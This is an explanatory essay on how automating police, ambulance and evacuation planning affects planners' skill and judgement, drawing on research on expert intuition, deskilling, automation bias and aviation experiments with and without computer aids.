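# How automating police and emergency planning changes the skill and judgement of human planners

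## Operational planning, the judgement it takes and the parts now automated

Operational planning means deciding where people and vehicles go, when, and with what instructions, either in advance or as events unfold. A police sergeant does it when drawing up the night's patrols, and a county official does it when deciding what time to evacuate a town ahead of a fire. Police forces and emergency services increasingly plan with decision-support software, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Some of this software forecasts where crime will occur, and some proposes which vehicle to send. General-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can also draft the written assessments that plans are based on.

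Whether such software improves a service depends partly on its accuracy and partly on what happens to craft knowledge, the knowledge, skill and judgement that officers and planners gain from experience. A planner who works from a forecast for ten years may lose the ability to plan without one, or may become good at something else. Finding out which has happened requires knowing what the work demanded before the software was introduced.

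### Four planning tasks

Patrol planning relies on the fact that crime clusters. The College of Policing (2026), the professional body for police in England and Wales, estimates that about a quarter of a city's crime happens in 1% of its places and about half in 5%. A planner has to know where those places are and who is on shift, and to predict where offences will concentrate next and how a patrol will affect them. *Hot spots policing*, the College's summary of the research, reports a small benefit to areas next to those patrolled, although many officers expect patrols to displace crime there. Only one of the pooled studies showed significant displacement. The planner then decides which places to visit, in what order and for how long. The College considers a stay of 10 to 16 minutes ideal, with unpredictable movement between places, but is uncertain which activity works best during the stay.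 These decisions also involve value judgements that are easy to miss. A plan that only minimises recorded offences treats a stolen bicycle and a stabbing alike unless someone weights them, and it ignores residents who dislike a police car outside every evening.

Planning a large public event allows more time but involves far less repetition. *Command structure and role profiles* (College of Policing, 2013) divides command among three roles. The gold commander sets the strategy and is accountable for the policing of the event, the silver commander turns the strategy into a tactical plan, and bronze commanders carry out parts of it in their own area or function. Commanders need to predict how groups will behave towards each other and towards the police, so they need to know who is coming, what those people have done before and how tense the host community is. *Intelligence* (College of Policing,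 2013) suggests appointing an officer to collect, analyse and circulate this information before, during and after the event.

Much of the gold commander's own work is making value judgements. Gold may define which outcomes are preferred, acceptable and unacceptable. Gold may also choose a policing style, and the College of Policing notes in *Strategic planning* that this style affects how the public sees the operation. An objective such as "ensuring public safety" is inadequate unless the commander can show how that operation would guarantee it.

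Ambulance dispatchers do comparable work in minutes or less. They must know what the caller reports and where every vehicle is, and predict how fast a patient will deteriorate, how long each crew will take and where the next call may come from. Then they send a crew, hold one back or divert one already on the road. *Emergency medical dispatch*, by Hitt, Williams and Edwards, reports interviews with nine British dispatchers about cardiac arrests. They said that a cardiac arrest almost always goes first, and that they would probably send a crew past a critically ill patient to reach one, even if they thought the person in arrest was beyond help. Nine interviews are too few to establish national practice, but they show that a priority rule that looks technical can involve a choice about whose life to put first.

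Evacuation planning requires the most information. In its *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance*, FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, asks planners to map residents who cannot drive, nursing homes, jails, campsites, road capacities and chokepoints. Planners must then predict when the fire will arrive and how long people will take to hear the warning, react and clear the roads. The order must go out early enough for people to leave before the fire arrives. An order given too early may empty a town unnecessarily and lead residents to ignore the next alert, while a late one can trap them in traffic. Weighing these errors is a value judgement, so local plans must also specify who has the legal authority to give the order.

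Telling people to leave may be the wrong instruction. In the 2018 Camp Fire in California, jammed roads and advancing flames forced responders to direct people into car parks and cleared fields. NIST, the US standards agency, revised its *ESCAPE* guidance in 2025 and now urges communities to designate such refuges beforehand. It also replaced the term "trigger point" with "decision zone", because responders objected that the old term suggested a snap reaction when in practice they watch many changing conditions at once.

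### How experienced commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, asked whether fire commanders decide the way textbook decision theory describes, by listing their options, scoring each one and picking the highest score. They interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a demanding incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point at which another course of action had been possible. They identified 156 such points across the 32 incidents.

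The officers compared options for only 18 of the decisions. For 127, they recognised a familiar kind of situation, which brought a typical response to mind. They made almost four in five decisions in under a minute and mostly did not feel they had decided anything.

This led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which the commander evaluates options one at a time instead of comparing them. The commander matches the scene to a familiar pattern, which suggests a plausible action, and then imagines that action playing out in the building at hand. If it works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander amends it, and only if no amendment would work does the commander evaluate the next most plausible action in the same way.

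Experience also helps planners notice when a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern. One fire officer led a crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had too little effect, and the house was very hot but oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which years of ordinary fires had taught him to notice.

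The study is better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide, because the researchers set out to study how decisions were made and not whether they were correct. The officers also spoke from memory, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and nobody formally measured agreement between coders. Officers deliberated much more often during a fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had faced. They deliberated at eight of its 22 decision points, nearly always in a group, and had to invent options at four more. In all the other incidents together, they deliberated at ten of 134 decision points.

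### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein came to admire experts through such work, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting their mistakes. They set out to find where they disagreed, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. How sure the person feels is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement feel the same to the person making them.

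Regularity without accurate feedback can be worse than no regularity. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting.

Patrol planning partly shares this problem. Crime does concentrate in certain places, but planners cannot see the burglaries a patrol prevents, and officers who go where they expect trouble will record more of it there because they are present to record it. The College of Policing finds that officers are often sceptical of hot spots policing and may assume that their own judgement is at least as good as statistical analysis of where crime occurs. On Kahneman and Klein's account, that confidence does not show whether the judgement is sound,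 and algorithms tend to do better than people with weak regularities like this one because they apply the same faint cues every time. In a review they cite of 136 comparisons, algorithms did better than professionals in 63 and worse in eight, with no difference in the rest. Most of those comparisons came from clinical psychology and medicine, so they apply to patrols only by analogy.

Event planning meets neither condition well. Large events are few, and each brings a different crowd. If an event passes peacefully, the plan may have been good or excessive, or there may never have been a threat. Intelligence analysts, whose work feeds these plans, appear on a list that Kahneman and Klein reproduce of professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

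Dispatchers come closest to meeting the conditions for developing skilled judgement, because they handle many calls and soon learn whether a crew arrived when expected. But they rarely find out whether another patient would have lived if the crew had gone there first. Kahneman and Klein call having skill in some parts of a job but not in others "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the norm among professionals.

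The same distinction applies to evacuation. Kahneman and Klein consider firefighting a fairly regular environment, so a fire chief's reading of smoke may deserve a good deal of trust. But hardly anyone orders enough mass evacuations to learn from them, and skill at reading smoke does not prepare a chief to estimate how long 40,000 people, the number who had to leave in the Camp Fire, will take to get out on a handful of roads.

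Any claim that automation destroys expertise therefore has to consider whether the judgement being replaced was reliable. A service loses little when software replaces judgement that was never reliable, but losing the skill that got the crew out of the burning house is serious, and the loss may go unnoticed until the next unusual fire.

### What software now does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that machines can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. In ambulance dispatch, software might locate the vehicles, estimate their arrival times, recommend one and transmit the order to its crew, or it might only locate the vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues added that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create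 new coordination work.

At the gathering stage, British police are piloting tools that transcribe audio and analyse video, according to *Policing and AI*, a page from the UK research network SPRITE+. Seven forces in England and Wales also run vans with live facial recognition, according to *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026).

Crime forecasting is a form of automated analysis. The Dutch police introduced a forecasting system nationally, and in August 2025 the British government announced a prototype of its own, with £4 million of initial funding and nationwide deployment due by 2030. Karanasios describes the British prototype as combining crime mapping with behavioural analysis, using data from police, councils and social services. Avon and Somerset Police use Qlik Sense, also an analytical tool, to monitor how likely people are to reoffend. Evacuation planners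 can likewise use models of fire spread and clearance time, which FEMA recommends for working out where to set decision points.

Tools for choosing propose the action itself. They include patrol schedule optimisers, which compute routes and timings from a forecast, and programs that recommend which ambulance to send. In English police control rooms, Untrite Thrive helps staff decide how to allocate resources. SPRITE+ lists the optimisation of resource allocation among current uses but names no forces and gives no numbers, so it is harder to tell how far planners follow such tools than to confirm that they exist.

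People still carry out most of the action, and police chiefs in Britain have agreed that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. But this principle protects human judgement less than it seems to, because when a tool officially limited to analysis highlights six streets on a map for a sergeant with two cars, most of the choice about where to send them has already been made.

Promoters offer general-purpose language models to police for several stages of planning, from gathering information to choosing a course of action. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) lists summarising intelligence, triaging demand, drafting reports and supporting frontline decisions among the uses promoted. Staff can put a model to a new use just by writing a prompt, and they often start without any formal rollout. Relins and Birks argue that these models differ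 in kind from older tools, because a burglary forecast has an error rate that can be calculated, while a fluent threat assessment has no agreed standard of correctness and can mislead even when each sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use until better evidence exists. Before the paper was published, West Midlands Police had already relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot assistant when planning for a football match in November 2025.

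### Deskilling, skill shift and automation bias

Deskilling is one of several distinct concerns about these tools that people often confuse. It means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes it over. A dispatcher is deskilled if, after years of accepting the recommended vehicle, they can no longer work out from a map which crew to send. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns designers that people may lose relevant knowledge or skills in the long term if they are less actively involved in a system.

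A skill shift is a change in which skills the work needs or in who holds them, and it is not necessarily a net loss. A sergeant may stop drawing up patrol routes and become good at noticing when a forecast uses outdated records. Or the knowledge may move to an analyst at headquarters, so that the sergeant knows less but the force as a whole may know as much as before.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. A commander shows it by sending officers to an address that software has flagged as violent without opening the record behind the flag, though the commander may be able to read that record. Unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the aid switched off, helps distinguish this bias from deskilling. Deskilled planners do worse without the aid than they once did, while planners with automation bias may do as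 well as ever without it and make mistakes only when the aid is on and wrong.

Confirmation bias, which can occur with or without automation, means seeking or accepting information because it fits what one already believes. For example, a planner who expects trouble from a group of supporters may read only the reports of trouble. When planners use software, this bias becomes hard to separate from automation bias, since a planner may accept a false output because a computer produced it, because it fits the planner's beliefs, or both. To tell which, one would have to know whether the same planner would have accepted an output that contradicted those beliefs just as readily.

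Deskilling does the most harm during manual fallback, when a system fails and staff return to methods such as paper dispatch. They must then do without software, at short notice, work that they no longer practise day to day. A control room that hired all its dispatchers after the software arrived may have nobody who has ever worked from paper.

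## Theories of what automation does to skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how a workplace can come to depend on skills that its staff no longer have. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about people who monitor automated industrial plants and take control when something goes wrong. Dispatchers who approve a computer's recommendations are in much the same position.

### Skill that fades through disuse

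Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Much of the remaining work is hard, such as diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before, while the easy work that kept operators in practice disappears. Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Yet operators need more skill during a failure than on an ordinary shift, because the process is behaving abnormally.

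Even experienced operators can also lose track of the situation within a single shift. In manually run plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A dispatcher who allocates crews unaided knows which ambulance is about to leave the hospital and which bridge is shut. One who has spent the evening approving a system's recommendations knows less about the situation if the system fails, and has to piece it together while calls keep coming in.

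Supervising an automated system does little to keep people in practice. Even highly motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Managers install software because they think it chooses better than the dispatcher, then ask the dispatcher to judge whether its choices are right.

Early results may hide the problem, because the first people to supervise an automated system learned the job without it. An unannounced drill on paper would test the theory by comparing three groups: dispatchers hired after the software arrived, colleagues who had once worked without it, and people who still allocate crews by hand. If all three did equally well, disuse would not be eroding the skill. The theory also implies that staff with the most dependable software should do worst, because they get the least practice. Some of Bainbridge's evidence applies poorly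 to planning because it concerns physical control, such as the timing of adjustments to a process, but her argument about memory applies better.

Bainbridge recommends that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, by practising on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody foresaw, so training also has to cover general strategies. Operators may need the most training on the systems that fail least often, because they seldom have to take over.

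More recent papers differ on how easily lost skill can be recovered. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as simple to reverse in principle, by restoring the lost practice, and easy to detect, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. A police force that never scored its sergeants' patrol plans has no such baseline. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that an organisation that withdraws a system may lack skilled staff and confidence in human decisions. Both could be right, since one person can start practising again while an organisation may have nobody left to teach the skill. But Frimpong's argument is conceptual. One of its two cases is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, and Frimpong concedes that no public record shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement.

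### Trusting the software too much or too little

Planners lose practice only if they rely on the software, and many do not. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three problems with how people use and apply automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate functions without due regard for how people will then perform.

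A dispatcher misuses allocation software by sending the ambulance it recommends even though they have heard on the radio that the crew is stuck in traffic. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a more serious case, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

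Disuse often follows false alarms, and even a fairly accurate tool can produce many of them. Suppose that one emergency call in 100 involves a weapon, and that a tool flags 90% of those calls and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 calls, it flags 90 of the 100 with a weapon and 495 of the 9,900 without, so roughly five in six warnings are false. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare an event is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. A sergeant who sends cars to places where burglaries are forecast and finds them quiet every night may also stop opening the forecast, even though the patrols may have kept the burglars away.

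Abuse would occur if a control room bought allocation software, cut half its dispatchers and left the rest to approve recommendations for twice the area. Their job would consist of whatever the software could not do, which is where Bainbridge's argument begins. With no time to check the recommendations, they might well begin to misuse the software.

The theory predicts that planners will check a tool less closely the longer it has worked well, and ignore it more often after false alarms. The effect of workload is harder to predict. Bainbridge cites an older study in which people let the computer do most of the assigning when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Parasuraman and Riley warn that these factors interact and that individuals differ widely, so results from one control room would not confirm or refute the theory.

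### Skill that moves to the screen

Planners may also gain a skill as they lose one. In her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff made this case about workers whose jobs had recently been computerised. Her sites included three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank and an insurer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. She coined the word "informating" for what she saw there. Her website defines it as the translation of activities, objects and events into information. According to a 1988 review in the Los Angeles Times, "action-centered" work, which relies on physical cues and talk, gives way to "intellective" work, in which employees spend the day making sense of data on a screen.

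A sergeant who once learned about an estate from its broken street lights and shopkeepers' gossip may now learn about it from patterns in recorded offences. The new skill is interpreting those patterns. If burglary reports stop, for example, the burglaries may have stopped, or residents may have given up calling the police. But some cues are never recorded. A temperature sensor could have shown the fire officer in the burning house how hot it was, but not that the fire was oddly quiet.

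If Zuboff is right, experienced users of a crime dashboard should notice faulty data that newcomers miss, even if they know the streets less well than their predecessors did. If they are no better at this than newcomers, the old skill has gone and nothing has replaced it. One possible reason, which Bainbridge offered as speculation, is that a display that is very easy to read may teach people little, because they remember information better when they have had to work out what it means.

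### Discretion that moves to the designers

The new skill may also belong to someone else. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case, in two parts of Dutch government. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, though they were still formally responsible for it. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision without them.

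Speeding fines changed in much the same way. Until 1990, an officer who stopped a driver could decide a warning was enough, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems. Designers had to define vague terms and turn the law into decision trees, and a court rejected their version of the rules on students' travel expenses. The designers of a patrol forecast make comparable choices when they decide how much a recent burglary should count against an older one, and the sergeant who receives the map may never learn that they made a choice.

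Both Dutch systems applied fixed rules to thousands of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether the same change would happen in policing. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) still limited their main claim to large administrative agencies, but thought predictive policing was already shifting decisions from officers to designers and data analysts. They also report evidence that discretion does not simply move from staff to designers and analysts. One study found that Dutch inspectors behaved strategically to protect their discretion from new software, and another found that front-line staff continued to interpret rules, but out of sight.

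If discretion has moved from sergeants to designers, sergeants who receive the same forecast should produce similar patrol plans, and those plans should change mainly when designers change the settings. This would not show that the sergeants had lost skill, because they might still plan well if their force allowed it, at least until they had gone some years without practice. Designers also do not gain a sergeant's knowledge of the streets when they gain the power to decide.

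### Joh on the deskilling of police

In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019), Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, applies the idea of deskilling to police work. Joh writes that officers spend most of a patrol directing traffic, attending accidents, settling disputes or just driving around. Machines could take over much of this, along with paperwork and transporting people under arrest. They have also begun to take over work that people regard as central to the job. Forecasting programs pick out places where crime is likely, and police in Chicago used a computer-generated list of people at high risk of gun violence to decide whom to visit. In Joh's view, software increasingly does the work of forming suspicion, which once seemed exclusively human.

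Joh takes the mechanism from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who wrote about factory work in the 1970s. In his account, a metalworker who once filed parts by hand now operates a machine, and needs to know less each time the machine is improved. Workers lose old skills without learning new ones, and employers can then keep wages low. A year earlier, in *Automated Policing*, Joh had used the example of London's taxi drivers, who memorise a map of the city but need it less now that navigation apps exist.

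*The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* argues that American courts have less reason to defer to police officers if software forms their suspicions. Courts give officers' judgements the benefit of the doubt because they assume that officers have special expertise. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the ruling that allowed police to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, the Supreme Court pointed to one officer's 30 years of experience in detecting thieves. The paper also suggests that forces may need fewer people. Small departments might keep only a few officers to run the systems, while large cities might use cheap automated surveillance to police far more intensively. Any remaining human supervisors might be unable to tell when a machine was wrong.

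Joh also expects a social loss. Writing a ticket or helping at an accident is dull work, but it is how officers and residents get to know each other. Joh doubts that automation will free officers to spend more time with the public, because it removes these ordinary reasons for contact and because residents may distrust a stop that began with a prediction nobody can explain.

She leaves open how people will fit into a reorganised force, how much control they should keep over its machines, and whether possible benefits, such as less crime and less unnecessary police violence, would justify the loss of contact with the public. When she wrote, no court had ruled on whether police may rely on a suspicion algorithm.

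Joh calls deskilling inevitable, but cites no measurements of officers' skills. Officers will not necessarily lose the ability to do a task because a machine can do it, so the claim that they will needs evidence. The taxi example shows only that a skill has become less necessary. The argument about courts also assumes that officers have the expertise judges credit them with, which critics doubted long before the software was introduced. A direct test would ask officers to explain, from observation alone, why a person or place deserves attention. If those who had used suspicion software for years did as well as those who had not, that would be evidence against Joh's prediction.

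### Losing practice in moral judgement

A planner may forecast as well as ever but become worse at noticing what matters morally, which philosophers call moral deskilling. They argue that people develop practical wisdom by using it, so they lose practice when technology makes their decisions for them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate this literature, so the idea has been tested less than it has been developed.

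Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the ability at stake, mainly using military examples. Following Aristotle, they think a good commander sees what a situation calls for through trained perception, usually without applying a rule. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that could make a human hesitate to fire. An evacuation planner with this ability would notice that the fastest way to clear a town leaves the nursing home until last.

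Wood and Rebera argue that machines lack this ability because nobody can codify it. They add that if anyone could, someone would probably have programmed it already. This argument is weak because the systems they discuss learn patterns that nobody wrote down.

Wood and Rebera raise deskilling as an objection to their own proposal for using opaque systems, whose inner workings users cannot see. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress run down. In their view, a commander should delegate to an opaque system only when they would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the necessary decisions, and one who delegates but finishes the day with judgement to spare has delegated too much. Wood and Rebera expect such sparing use to keep people in practice. They admit that they have no sure remedy if commanders always delegate the same task first, but suggest that reflecting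 on one's own decline could turn deskilling into "re-skilling", in which technical skills give way to humanistic ones such as self-knowledge and judgement.

This rule hardly fits a patrol forecast that a force uses on every shift, whether or not the sergeant is overloaded. It would also leave a commander with no spare capacity if a second emergency began that evening. And it depends on people noticing that their judgement is getting worse, although confidence is a poor guide to skill. Researchers could still test the reskilling claim by planting errors and morally important details in a planning exercise and checking whether regular users of the software have become better at knowing when to overrule it.

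### When the lost judgement was poor

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, for outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of the studies. The later, larger review that Kahneman and Klein cite had similar results.

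A statistical prediction rule typically gives each of a few cues a fixed weight, the same for every case, and adds them up. For a patrol forecast, the cues might be last month's burglaries on a street, the day of the week and the distance from the nearest bar. Lewis Goldberg showed the value of this consistency in 1970. He built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from test scores, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

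Inconsistent judgement at the Dutch grants office could affect how much support students received. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Officials also gave women smaller grants on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Computers ended such decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them.

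Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule the formula. His example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. The formula still predicts that he will go, but anyone who knows about the leg should predict that he won't. For a planner, the equivalent might be a closed bridge or a march that has changed its route. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often and overrule good predictions. Spotting real exceptions is a skill worth keeping, but it is hard to practise because they are rare.

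Meehl's case for formulas over expert judgement is weaker for patrols and large events, where reliable records of outcomes are lacking. A formula needs those records as much as a person needs feedback. The studies behind his case also compared only predictions, but planners have to choose between outcomes.

When a system fails, staff can fall back on a simple rule instead of intuition. During a power cut, for example, they can apply a rule that adds up four numbers on paper, as long as they have the numbers. A service that uses a forecasting model that needs a computer might therefore do well to keep a simpler rule on paper as a backup.

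### Rival predictions

These accounts can all be partly true of one control room, but each would have trouble with different findings.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse (Bainbridge) | Unaided performance falls, most of all among staff who never worked without the software | All staff do equally well in outage drills |
| Misuse and disuse of tools (Parasuraman and Riley) | Planners check reliable tools less and ignore tools that raise false alarms | A tool's record makes no difference to how planners use it |
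| Skill shift (Zuboff) | Planners read data better as they lose direct knowledge of places | Experienced users miss as much faulty data as newcomers |
| Shift of discretion (Bovens and Zouridis) | Sergeants' plans become alike and change when designers change the settings | Sergeants with the same forecast still plan very differently |
| Police deskilling (Joh) | Officers become worse at forming and explaining suspicion unaided | Long-term users of suspicion software do as well as other officers |
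| Reskilling (Wood and Rebera) | Technical skill fades, but planners get better at knowing when to overrule software | Planners lose the technical skill and overrule no more wisely |
| Statistical prediction (Meehl) | Forecasts improve when rules replace judgement, and most overrides make them worse | Planners' own forecasts or overrides regularly beat the rule |

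## Evidence from aviation and medicine

Researchers can test most of these predictions only by switching an aid off, or making it give wrong advice, and measuring what people then do. They have done this mainly with pilots and doctors, because they can give every pilot the same emergency in a simulator and check a doctor's findings against laboratory results. Two of the aviation experiments concern planning itself.

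### Practising flight planning with and without a computer

Before a flight, a pilot has to work out the heading, ground speed, flying time and fuel. For *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University, Volz (2018) interviewed pilots about this work. They preferred to let software do the calculations, but they also made their own rough estimates to catch absurd answers caused by mistyped numbers. They thought beginners should learn to plan by hand first, because beginners tend to accept whatever the software shows.

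Volz then tested whether using the software preserves the manual skill. Fifty-nine students who had never planned a flight learned to use the E6-B, a hand-held calculating dial, and practised until they could pass a test without errors. They then attended five sessions, two weeks apart, and answered six questions in each without being told their results. Volz randomly assigned them to three groups. The manual group always used the dial, the alternating group switched between the dial and a tablet program, and the automated group used the tablet in the three middle sessions. Everyone used the dial in the first and last sessions. Forty-six students completed all five. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

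| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Automated | 78% | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

Between the first and last sessions, the automated group's score fell by about 40 percentage points and the manual group's by about 20, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The three groups' scores in the last session alone did not differ significantly. However, the automated group took about ten minutes in that session, compared with seven for the manual group, and rated the work more than twice as demanding.

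The manual group's results suggest that practice alone is not enough. The group's accuracy dropped within the first two weeks and never recovered, although its members cut their time from 12 minutes in the second session to seven in the last. Kahneman and Klein would expect people who practise without feedback to become faster without becoming more accurate.

The alternating group most resembles a control room that follows Bainbridge's advice and has staff work by hand part of the time. Its final accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either other group, but its members found returning to the dial less demanding than the automated group did. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, the journal version by Volz and Dorneich, concludes that using the automation did not provide the practice needed to keep the skill. Regular manual sessions would probably make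 an outage less demanding, but this experiment gives little reason to think they would keep staff accurate unless someone also marked the work and explained the mistakes. The students had also only just learned the skill, and a planner with 20 years' experience may forget it much more slowly.

### When the computer suggests a plan first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew routes on a map, and the software worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also request a route that kept within set limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the software displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

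In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and recommended a risky eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only draw routes chose this route, as did three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who received one automatically. With so few pilots, this difference could easily be due to chance. The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain how a suggestion can mislead an experienced planner.

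Nine of the ten pilots who received the bad suggestion worked out alternatives in detail. Several plotted a better route to the west, rejected it because it crossed moderate turbulence towards the end, and went back to the computer's route. They didn't consider what would happen on the computer's route if the forecast was wrong. In effect, they judged their own alternative more strictly than the computer's suggestion. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this behaviour.

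The effect was clearer in an easier case, where pilots had to get around a line of storms. Of the 20 pilots whose computer could suggest routes, 18 took its suggestion, which passed close to the storms, and none worked out a route on the other side. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose that path, and six kept farther away. They had to choose each leg on a close-up map, so they thought about where the storms might move. All the chosen routes were acceptable, so the extra caution made no difference here, but the same habit would have helped with the trap.

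Suggestions also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. All but one of the 20 pilots with suggestions went north.

This experiment is the one that most resembles patrol and evacuation planning, where a planner also has several defensible options and an uncertain forecast. It suggests that planners should sketch their own plan before they see the computer's. However, none of the three versions forced pilots to work in that order, and a dispatcher with a caller on the line would not have time to do so.

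### Airline pilots without their automation

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and human judgement, treats aviation as the best-established model of how automation affects skill. It relies on a 2014 experiment in which Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the flying aids off, yet the group's hand-eye skills had largely survived. While flying the approach to the airport area by hand, the pilots left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

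The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and diagnosing faults. In one test they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows the aircraft's progress along it. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they were supposed to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

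Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When an altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

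About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose the skill when they stop following what the computer is doing. If so, attentive supervision can preserve a skill. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse. Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but does not prove that automation weakened them.

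If this pattern is general, planners are at greater risk of losing skill than pilots, because almost none of their work relies on hand-eye skill. Keeping track of crews during an outage is the kind of task the pilots struggled with.

### Missed problems and false instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how well people check an aid that is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students did a simple flight simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

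Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not announce it, and an error of commission is following a false instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the false instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. These students had no established skill to lose, so their errors were due to automation bias, not deskilling.

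Even so, the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, against 84 for the others. Skitka's averages imply that using the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid were wrong on about one event in five. An emergency service must also weigh how serious each error is, since missing one cardiac arrest may matter more than choosing the right ambulance for a dozen minor injuries.

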